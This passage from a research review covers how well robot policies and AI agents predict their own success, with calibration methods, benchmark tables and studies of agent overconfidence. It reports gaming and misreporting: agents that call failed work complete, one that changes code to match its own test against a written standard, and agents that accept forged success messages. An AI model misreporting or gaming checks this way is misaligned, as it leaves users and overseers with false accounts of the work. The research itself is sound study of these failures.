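The two numbers *α* and *β* come from a small set of attempts with known outcomes. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the parts of an action. Nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, for example, but large wrist turns may be rare. Their *action-wise* version fits a separate curve to each of the seven probabilities before averaging them. This reduced calibration error by almost 20% in some cases.

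Neither correction gives the estimate much ability to distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. With the prompt ensemble, OpenVLA's Brier score on the first group of tasks fell from 0.150 to 0.145. A robot that reported its true success rate of 82.8% before every attempt would have scored better, at 0.142. Gu and colleagues also tested two models on LIBERO and found that measures based on token probabilities separated failures from successes little better than chance, with average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62.

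In Zollo and Zemel's tests, the calibration of success estimates improved until about halfway through the attempt, then levelled off or got worse again. Late in a failed attempt, the robot may have knocked over a bottle and have no way to recover, but the model can still assign a high probability to the robot's next movement.

Many recent policies don't provide action probabilities. *Diffusion* and *flow-matching* policies start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a smooth movement. The network computes how to adjust the numbers at each step, but not the probability of the finished movement, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. One could generate many movements for the same situation and measure how much they differ. But this takes extra computing, and a wide spread may be harmless, because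 a robot can often pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right.

### Counting familiar situations with coin flips

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates success from the network's internal features, so it works with both kinds of policy. It does this in three steps, without changing the policy.

The first step is to summarise what the network computes from the camera images and the instruction, then add the robot's state, such as the position of its arm and whether its gripper is open. The result is a list of numbers that describes the current moment.

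Second, a small additional network scores how unfamiliar the current moment is compared with the successful demonstrations. It also receives the number of steps since the start, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests failure after the lift.

Third, they take the average or the maximum of the unfamiliarity scores so far and convert it into a probability by Platt scaling, fitted on attempts that include both successes and failures. A higher score can only lower the probability. If the fitted curve were 1/(1 + e^(4*u* − 3)), for instance, a score *u* of 0.1 would give a 93% chance of success and a score of 1 would give 27%.

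The second step uses a *coin-flip network*. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) introduced this kind of network to help software agents seek out places they had rarely visited. Here, each moment in the demonstrations gets a random label, +1 or −1, and the network is trained to predict it.

Suppose the same situation appears *n* times, each time with a new coin flip. No network can predict the flips, so the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the *n* labels. If the situation appeared once, the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. If it appeared twice, the four equally likely pairs of labels have averages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their squares are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is ½ on average. In general, with E for the average over all possible flips,

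E[((*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*)²] = *n* / *n*² = 1/*n*

because the square of each label is 1, while the products of different labels average to zero. The squared output is therefore an estimate of one divided by the count, and a rare situation gets a high score.

A single coin gives a very rough estimate. After a moment has appeared twice, the square of the coin's average is either 0 or 1, while the true value is ½. Huang and colleagues use 64 coins for each moment, which reduces the standard error to at most 18% of the true value. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, but a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the score works as an approximate count of similar moments.

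### Before and during the attempt

Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on a version of OpenVLA and on π0.5, a flow-matching policy. They used the standard LIBERO tasks and two altered versions, LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which change things like the objects, the camera position and the lighting. A robot that always reported its success rate *p* would have a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The table uses this score as a baseline, calculated from the actual success rate for each group of tasks or type of change, which a robot would not know in advance.

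| Tasks | Policy | Constant guess | VLAConf before moving | VLAConf during the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | OpenVLA | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Standard | π0.5 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| LIBERO-Pro | OpenVLA | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| LIBERO-Pro | π0.5 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.033 |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

Before the robot moves, VLAConf's estimate is about as good as the constant guess, so a person deciding whether to start the robot would learn little from it beyond the overall success rate for that kind of task. It still does better than the alternatives Huang and colleagues tried on OpenVLA, including a prompt ensemble, which took 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

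During an attempt, VLAConf predicts success much better than a constant guess does. With π0.5 on the standard tasks, its AUROC halfway through the attempt was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier trained on the same kind of internal features.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a running robot. Huang and colleagues defined "halfway" after the fact, as half the time a successful attempt took to succeed. Gu and colleagues note that a LIBERO simulation stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise runs to a time limit, so a detector could identify every failure just by counting seconds. They avoided this by cutting all attempts at a task to the same length. In VLAConf's test, the halfway point generally comes later in a failed attempt than in a successful one. The highest score so far is therefore taken over more steps, and it can never fall, so some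 of the apparent skill may come from the attempt's length.

Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt curve for each altered set of tasks, using attempts whose outcomes they knew. This is another limit on the results for altered scenes, because a robot that works in bad lighting for the first time has no such attempts to fit the curve to.

They also ran 151 attempts on a real robot arm:

| Task | Successes | Constant guess | VLAConf |
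|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

On physical robots, VLAConf did worse than the constant guess on all three tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal "remains informative" there because its errors were larger on harder tasks. But a constant guess's errors also grow with difficulty, so this pattern is not evidence that VLAConf can predict which towel the robot will fail to fold.

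### When familiar does not mean likely to succeed

VLAConf assumes that, at the same stage of a task, a robot is more likely to succeed in a more familiar situation. This is reasonable for a policy trained to imitate, because its training included more examples of familiar situations. But the policy can still fail in a familiar situation or succeed in an unfamiliar one.

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts under altered lighting. Römer and colleagues tested whether different warning signals could tell failures from unfamiliar attempts that went well. They changed objects and starting positions in three simulated and two real tasks, which included folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. One method that measured only distance from familiar observations raised false alarms in 76% of successful attempts.

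A robot can also fail in a familiar scene. A coin-flip network counts how often people demonstrated something, not how reliably the robot can repeat it. After two hundred demonstrations of threading a needle, the task would be very familiar, but the robot might still miss the eye half the time. The Platt curve can lower the estimates for such a task overall, but it can't reverse their order, so the most familiar moments always get the highest estimates.

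The coin-flip network can also fail in situations very different from its training data, where Lobel and colleagues warn that its output tends to be close to zero. Since the output is one divided by the count, a value near zero means the network has seen the situation many times. They fix this by adding the output of a second, random network that never changes, so that a new situation starts with a count of about one. Without such a fix, which Huang and colleagues don't mention, a robot could be most confident in the scenes least like its training data.

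Römer and colleagues reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when there is both a run of unfamiliar observations and disorder among the movements the policy generates for the same moment. Disorder is high when the movements scatter without forming clear groups. It is low if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because each group is still tight. Requiring both signs caught 91% of failures and let 65% of successful attempts pass without an alarm. When either sign was enough, the method caught every failure but let only 5% of successful attempts pass.

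### Learning from failures

If familiarity is an unreliable guide, a robot could learn to predict failure directly from past attempts. SAFE does this with a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input at each moment and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues trained the network on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, labelling each attempt only by its final outcome, and then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

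In simulation, one version of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. For one policy, the features from failures at different tasks fell in the same region, which may explain why the detector also worked on new tasks. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the AUROC was 0.87 on known tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A detector may therefore be of little use on tasks very different from those it trained on.

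All these methods add something to a finished policy. CalVLA changes the policy, so that its own action probabilities reflect the likely outcome. Godwin paired moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, taken at about the same fraction of each attempt's duration. Training then reduced this penalty:

[max(0, 0.2 − *c*⁺ + *c*⁻)]²

Here *c*⁺ is the average probability of the chosen tokens in the successful attempt, and *c*⁻ is the same average in the failed one. The penalty is zero when *c*⁺ exceeds *c*⁻ by at least 0.2. If they are 0.85 and 0.80, the gap is 0.05, which is 0.15 short of 0.2, so the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225.

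On 100 test attempts at LIBERO's longer tasks, the AUROC for estimates made during the attempt, averaged over two fixed points, rose from 0.45 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.74. But the robot became slightly worse at the tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 58 attempts before the change, and the three retrained versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53. Godwin suggests that training may have changed which movement had the highest probability, or may have penalised correct early movements in attempts that failed later, but the experiment can't show which.

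A simple linear classifier that reads OpenVLA's internal features scored 0.64 without changing the policy. CalVLA, which retrains the policy, scored 0.10 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so it is unclear whether retraining predicts failure any better. In the smaller set of attempts that Godwin used to choose settings, the linear classifier scored 0.70 and CalVLA scored 0.63. CalVLA also ranks attempts without producing a calibrated probability. For now, a separate detector looks like the safer choice, because it can't make the robot perform worse.

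### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot that can't complete a task may still be useful if it asks for help in time. It needs a threshold for deciding when to ask, and *conformal prediction* can set one with a known rate of false alarms.

Suppose a robot completes 19 attempts successfully. The shop records the highest failure score from each attempt and sets the alarm threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If a twentieth successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the highest, and so triggers a false alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5%. This holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed.

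The guarantee covers only false alarms. It would hold even if the failure score were a random number, in which case the robot would ask for help in about 5% of both successful and failed attempts. To limit missed failures in the same way, the shop would need a set of failed attempts.

Like any estimate from a past record, the guarantee also assumes that the new attempt happens under the same conditions as the old ones, which may not hold in a new context. Römer and colleagues set thresholds for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their tests included altered objects and positions, and the robot raised false alarms in 16% of successful attempts. It detected only 72% of failures, and the version that detected 91% used a looser threshold without a guarantee. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on known tasks and applied them to new ones, false alarms exceeded the guaranteed rate in three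 of five tests.

Conformal prediction can also help a robot when an instruction is ambiguous. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which is set so that the remaining options include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. It acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do. Zollo and Zemel mention a system called KnowNo, which does this for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can't use it to predict whether its gripper will slip.

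Asking for help is worthwhile only if the help improves the result. Huang and colleagues had π0.5 hand control briefly to an expert policy, then take it back, in 300 simulated attempts:

| When the expert helped | Share of attempts with help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random attempts | 9% | 89.7% |
| At a fixed time | 9% | 91.0% |
| Lowest VLAConf confidence | 10% | 94.7% |
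| Lowest VLAConf confidence | 30% | 92.0% |
| At a fixed time | 27% | 94.0% |
| Always | 100% | 92.3% |

With VLAConf, 30 hand-offs to an expert reduced failures from 34 to 16. More hand-offs made the result worse, perhaps because the expert interrupted attempts that were going well. When about three in ten attempts got help, a simple timer did slightly better than VLAConf. The researchers chose which attempts should get help after looking at each one's risk from start to finish, which a working robot couldn't do.

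*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands over control while the robot is running. Its policy refines random numbers into a movement by adjusting them to raise a learned score of how well the movement fits the situation. The demonstrations determine how much the score should rise during this refinement. If the actual rise departs from this pattern at several decisions in a row, the robot stops and an expert takes over.

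In simulation, this signal had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 78% of failures, with false alarms in 8.5% of successes. The test combined normal scenes with seven kinds of altered ones, and the policy's success rate ranged from 39% to 94% across them. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from recognising difficult kinds of scene rather than from distinguishing successful and failed attempts in the same scene.

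Zhang and colleagues added the expert's rescues to the training data and retrained the policy. On a real two-armed robot, success at stacking blocks rose from 0% to 97% after 30 rescues, and success at folding clothes rose from 30% to 98% after 12. When a skilled person decided when to step in, instead of the robot asking for help, the same starting policy and amount of data led to success rates of only 58% and 55%, respectively. This suggests that the signal picked out moments from which the policy had more to learn, even if the AUROC overstates how well the signal predicts failure.

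In another test, the expert was an AI agent built on GPT-6 Astra that had first practised folding on the robot. After six rescues by the agent and one round of retraining, the robot folded the clothes in all 20 test attempts. Its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, as with the delivery robot's 20 successes in rain.

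## Can language models and software agents tell which tasks they will complete?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can estimate the probability that they will answer a question correctly, which the paper called P(IK), for "probability that I know". Software agents are language models that work through tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. They need a broader estimate, because an agent may know every fact it needs and still make a mistake at the fortieth step. Unlike most robot policies, an agent can put its estimate into words, so researchers can ask it for a percentage.

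### Estimates before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut began with 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each task to a model, told the model not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model separately attempted each task, and tests checked its code.

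The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning that some of these models do before they answer, because a model could have used it to solve the task and then rated its finished solution instead of estimating in advance.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks they could solve above those they could not more often than chance. In the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and also tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so better programming ability does not seem to improve self-assessment automatically. Most Claude models still ranked tasks worse than several of their rivals.

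### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their inflated estimates by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, and it could see all its earlier contracts and their results.

The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had. For two models released later, they replaced tasks that didn't fit this split. A sequence of nine contracts can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and each model went through all of them. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even, and one that always chose correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per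 contract. Because the models succeeded and failed on the same tasks, the experiment tests whether a model can recognise a generally hard task, but not whether it knows its own particular weaknesses.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, accepting only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even throughout. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. No model lowered its average estimate to the correct 50%, even after repeated failures.

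The models that earned more had barely improved at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. If a model accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can complete and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

(*a* − *b*) / 2

A model that accepts every contract has *a* = *b* = 1 and earns nothing, however well its estimates rank the contracts. If it accepts only contracts with higher estimates, and so takes 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents per contract from the same ranking. The models that learned from their failures mostly made this change. The shopkeeper could make the same correction by discounting a delivery robot's reports.

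Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were consistent with their estimates. For each amount of money a model might have at the time, they looked for the threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all decisions. They also indicate how the model weighs losses against gains, because at the threshold *t* it should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars, then

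*t* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

If *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, a threshold of 50% gives *u*(−1) = −1, so a dollar lost counts as much as a dollar gained. A threshold of 70% would give *u*(−1) = −2.33, so a loss would count more than twice as much as a gain. Every model was risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and that the models did poorly because those estimates were too high.

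This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. The models had to write the estimate and the decision on one line, which makes the two more likely to agree. A high threshold may also reflect a model discounting its own estimates rather than loss aversion. If a model succeeds only half the time when it estimates 70%, it should accept an even bet only when its estimate is at least 70%. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little and its acceptance rate a lot, which fits either explanation.

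### During and after a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent judges its chances better once it has started work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a fault in an existing software project. The agent could use its tools up to 70 times, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

For most of the ten models and settings, the estimates did not clearly improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest programmer in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to separate successes from failures rose at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it eventually became nearly as high on the failures. Models with hidden reasoning switched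 on did no better than the rest, which surprised the researchers.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had one session of a model, the worker, attempt each task and another session of the same model, the assessor, estimate the chance of success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average repair changes 107 lines of code across four files. In the first condition, the assessor made its estimate before the attempt and could read the project and the description of the fault. In the second, it made its estimate afterwards and could also read the *patch*, the set of changes the worker had made. In the third, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch.

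| Model | Actual success | Before: predicted | Before: AUROC | After: predicted | After: AUROC | Bug search: predicted | Bug search: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Opus 4.5's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Even if the difference is due to chance, it is odd that seeing the patch didn't clearly help, since the reviewer had everything the earlier assessor had plus the finished work.

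Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reading a plausible patch makes a reviewer more confident that it works. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the assessor gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because it would need to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewers were also at a disadvantage because they could read the code but not run it.

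The agents' own estimates scored worse than a constant guess. Guessing GPT-5.2 Codex's actual success rate of 35% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.23, better than the 0.31 that was the best score from its own estimates, including those from the bug search. The constant guess would score 0.17 for Gemini, compared with 0.51 for its best estimates, and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.26. A manager with a decent record of an agent's past work on similar tasks would have predicted its success better from that record than from the agent's estimate for each new task.

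Estimates made during the work fell as it progressed. A separate session read the record of the unfinished attempt at three points and looked for signs of confusion. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop was almost no help in predicting success, because confidence fell on both successful and failed attempts, and for Opus 4.5 it fell slightly more on the successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

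Barkan's Claude models had grown more confident as they worked. The contrast may come from the different models and tasks, or from the different questions asked. An agent asked whether it will finish may become more confident as it works, while a reviewer asked to look for confusion will usually find some in half-finished work. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) compared three families of other uncertainty measures over long agent runs and found that values measured partway through were also of limited use for predicting failure.

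### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

In the third condition, called *adversarial review*, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, before estimating the chance of success. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. Adversarial reviewers gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 72% for ordinary reviewers. Each adversarial review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

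In one case, a patch for an online library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields the software fetches. An ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and gave it 25%, because it correctly found that a later function would drop the identifier before anyone saw it.

But a reviewer told to find fault could also lower its estimates without finding anything useful. When most patches fail, lower numbers are closer to the truth on average even if the reviewer takes the same amount off every patch. To see which was happening, Kaddour and colleagues compared the reduction on patches that worked with the reduction on patches that failed:

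| Model | Reduction on working patches | Reduction on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

Adversarial review simply made GPT-5.2 Codex less confident about everything. Platt scaling can also lower the estimates, and by the right amount, without a second review. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while adversarial review cut it only to 0.30. But the AUROC is still 0.58, so most of the calibrated estimates must be close to 35%, and they are not much more informative than the constant guess.

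For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered the estimates more on patches that failed than on patches that passed. Recalibration couldn't have produced that difference, so the search seems to have found real bugs. The evidence is only suggestive, since neither result was statistically significant on its own.

Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much either. Before the attempt, the three models agreed on whether the patch would work in 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct, because the models nearly always predicted success. Adversarial reviewers agreed in 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so a preference for their own work does not explain the overconfidence.

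### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the two main studies. Results from the second half of 2026 are more scattered, but overconfidence is still common in agents.

In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary compared three models' advance estimates of their success on command-line tasks with their actual success rates over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a strong model with openly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

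On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21. Reporting its true success rate, 73%, for every task would have scored 0.20 or better, so its smaller error does not mean that it could distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. All three models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell further.

In *AgentTime*, also from October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to grade themselves after attempting a task. In preliminary experiments, agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and documentation, then guessed their score, from 0 to 100, on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average and often guessed about 80, regardless of how they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50.

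Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. Its average score was 96.8, so it could have overestimated by at most 3.2 points on average, which makes the result less impressive than it may seem. On one very large program, where the actual scores were 7 and 14.5, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identified that the work had gone badly but estimated their scores at around 70.

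Agents also misjudge how long they will take, which matters when a task has a time limit. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5 usually finished in under 20. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that the models could estimate how long such tasks usually take but not how long a particular run would take. The newer Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also mostly overestimated their times, whereas people usually underestimate theirs.

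Most users never ask for a percentage and just read the agent's closing message. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) examined 2,157 such messages from agents that had to keep extending their own code. The agent reported that the work was complete, without mentioning a failing check or missing feature, in 52% of failed steps and 73% of successful ones. If half of all steps succeed, a step with such a report has only a 58% chance of having succeeded, compared with 36% for a step with any other report.

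Few of these failures happened because the agents ran out of time. The agents typically stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed, and their own tests could contain the same mistakes as their code. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two items in a command to match a test it had written, even though this violated the written standard in its own files.

An agent may also trust false information from its surroundings. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026) disrupted websites while agents used them. Gemini 3.1 Pro once tried to return an item to a shop, received a forged message that the return had gone through, and stopped without checking the order. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every disrupted task finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude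 Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, and 55% and 58% of those had failed. The tasks were designed to mislead agents, so agents should do better in ordinary browsing.

Models do better when they only have to judge an answer. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 on 200 test items, close to the one human tester's 0.105. It would have scored 0.18 if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every item, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved, from 0.251 for Sonnet 4 to 0.183 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.145 for Sonnet 4.6. In *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), most of the 18 mainly older models tested scored well below people on "metacognition", but that score combines calibration with other tests, including a questionnaire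 designed for humans.

The gap between answers and agent tasks may exist partly because an answer is complete when the model rates it, while an agent's success depends on hidden tests and on other software and websites that may not behave as expected.

### Calibrators that use the whole run

Given records of past outcomes, some of Barkan's models learned to decline more contracts, but their ranking hardly improved. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026), Zhang, Xiong and Wu leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program, a *calibrator*, on complete records of the agent's runs.

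A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, as it writes. The calibrator turns these probabilities into 48 numbers that describe the run. Some measure how confidence changes from one step to the next, and others how unstable it is within a step. Others describe the first and last steps in particular, or the number of steps and their length. If **x** is the list of these numbers, the estimated chance of success is

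1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from past runs with known outcomes. This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple formula because labelled runs are expensive, and neural networks trained on 100 to 400 of them made larger and more erratic errors. The version in the table below also drops inputs that add little.

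| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Calibrator: ECE | Calibrator: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

ECE is expected calibration error. On the first two sets, the calibrator improved both scores substantially. On the hardest questions, nearly all the gain was in calibration, so the calibrator had mainly learned that the agent usually fails on them. The error of 0.031 is also less exact than it looks, because another language model judged which answers were correct, and it agreed with human experts only 90% to 95% of the time.

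Zhang and colleagues then tested calibrators on new sets of questions. One trained on short factual questions worked at least as well on another set of factual questions as a calibrator trained on that set. But when they trained one on multiple-choice questions from many subjects and applied it to the very hard expert questions, its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Its AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a calibrator trained on the expert questions. This suggests that the same signs still indicated a run was likely to fail, even though the agent's success rate was different. Someone who applies a calibrator to new work may therefore need only enough labelled runs to estimate how often the agent succeeds there.

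A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions at once had an error of 0.118 on GAIA, a separate set of tasks that require planning and the use of tools, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA directly. It ranked runs slightly worse, however (0.647 against 0.686). The method requires access to token probabilities. In these tests it rated runs that had already finished, so it could help a user decide whether to accept a result but not whether to start a task.

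### Training an agent on its eventual success

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October, trains the agent itself. Its main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. At every step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each job during training. Once an attempt had ended, every statement of confidence *c* in it earned the reward

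1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward favours honest estimates. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time from a certain point. A report of 20% earns 0.84 on average, a report of 80% earns only 0.48, and no report earns more than 20% does. A smaller term in the reward discouraged the agent from always reporting 0% or 100%, or else encouraged variety among its reports.

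Hathidara tried four versions of this training. Expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about a fifth of its jobs. Much of the drop in error came from lower confidence overall. Before training, average confidence was 48%, but only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts because failed attempts took many more steps. Hathidara acknowledges that the improvement in ranking is better evidence than the drop in calibration error.

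An agent's confidence can rank successes above failures for several reasons. It may be higher on a step because the job is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. In ALFWorld, a score that simply fell with each step separated successes from failures better than the agent's stated confidence did, for the same reason that a timer can detect failures in robot simulations. Hathidara removed this effect by looking only at the first three steps, where counting steps is no better than chance.

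Hathidara also compared attempts at the same job, to distinguish recognising an easy job from recognising a promising attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy job and one of six at a hard one, and always reports 80% for the easy job and 20% for the hard one. Over all 12 attempts its AUROC is 0.83, because it can tell which job is harder. Within either job its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it reports the same number for the attempts that succeed and those that fail.

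The trained agent turned out to be much like this one:

| What the AUROC compares | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Different jobs, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same job, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| All attempts, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

Training improved ranking across all attempts but not within a job, and none of the four versions of the training met the test for within-job foresight that Hathidara had set in advance. The clearest change was that, at its first step, before the game had responded to any action, the agent recognised jobs it would probably fail. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the version.

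Someone deciding whether to give the agent a job at all needs it to recognise hard jobs, just as the shopkeeper benefits from a robot that can only tell rain from dry weather. To decide whether to stop an attempt and start again, they need to know whether this attempt is going worse than another would. Training did produce some of that ability in a second text game, TextWorld, where the AUROC within a job rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts.

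## Does a machine know its own abilities better than an outside observer does?

Hathidara's trained agent became better at recognising jobs it would fail, but a separate program with a list of its past failures might have recognised them too. "Self-prediction" can mean a prediction from any of three sources:

- The machine's *report* is what it states about itself when someone asks.
- An *internal signal* is something another program reads from the machine's activity, such as the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a question. The machine's report may not reflect it.
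- The *record* is the machine's past results, which anyone who has them can use.

A machine's reported confidence, its internal signals and an outside observer's predictions can each be a good guide to its performance while the others are poor. For example, a delivery robot may report an 88% chance of success in all weathers, even though its motors draw more current on wet ground. A shopkeeper who keeps notes on its deliveries may predict its success better than either the reported figure or the motor current does.

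A machine's report about its own performance is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a prediction by an observer with the same information. A delivery robot that reports "I do worse in the rain" may be right without knowing itself, because this is true of most delivery robots and an observer could predict it too.

### Taking the self out of the question

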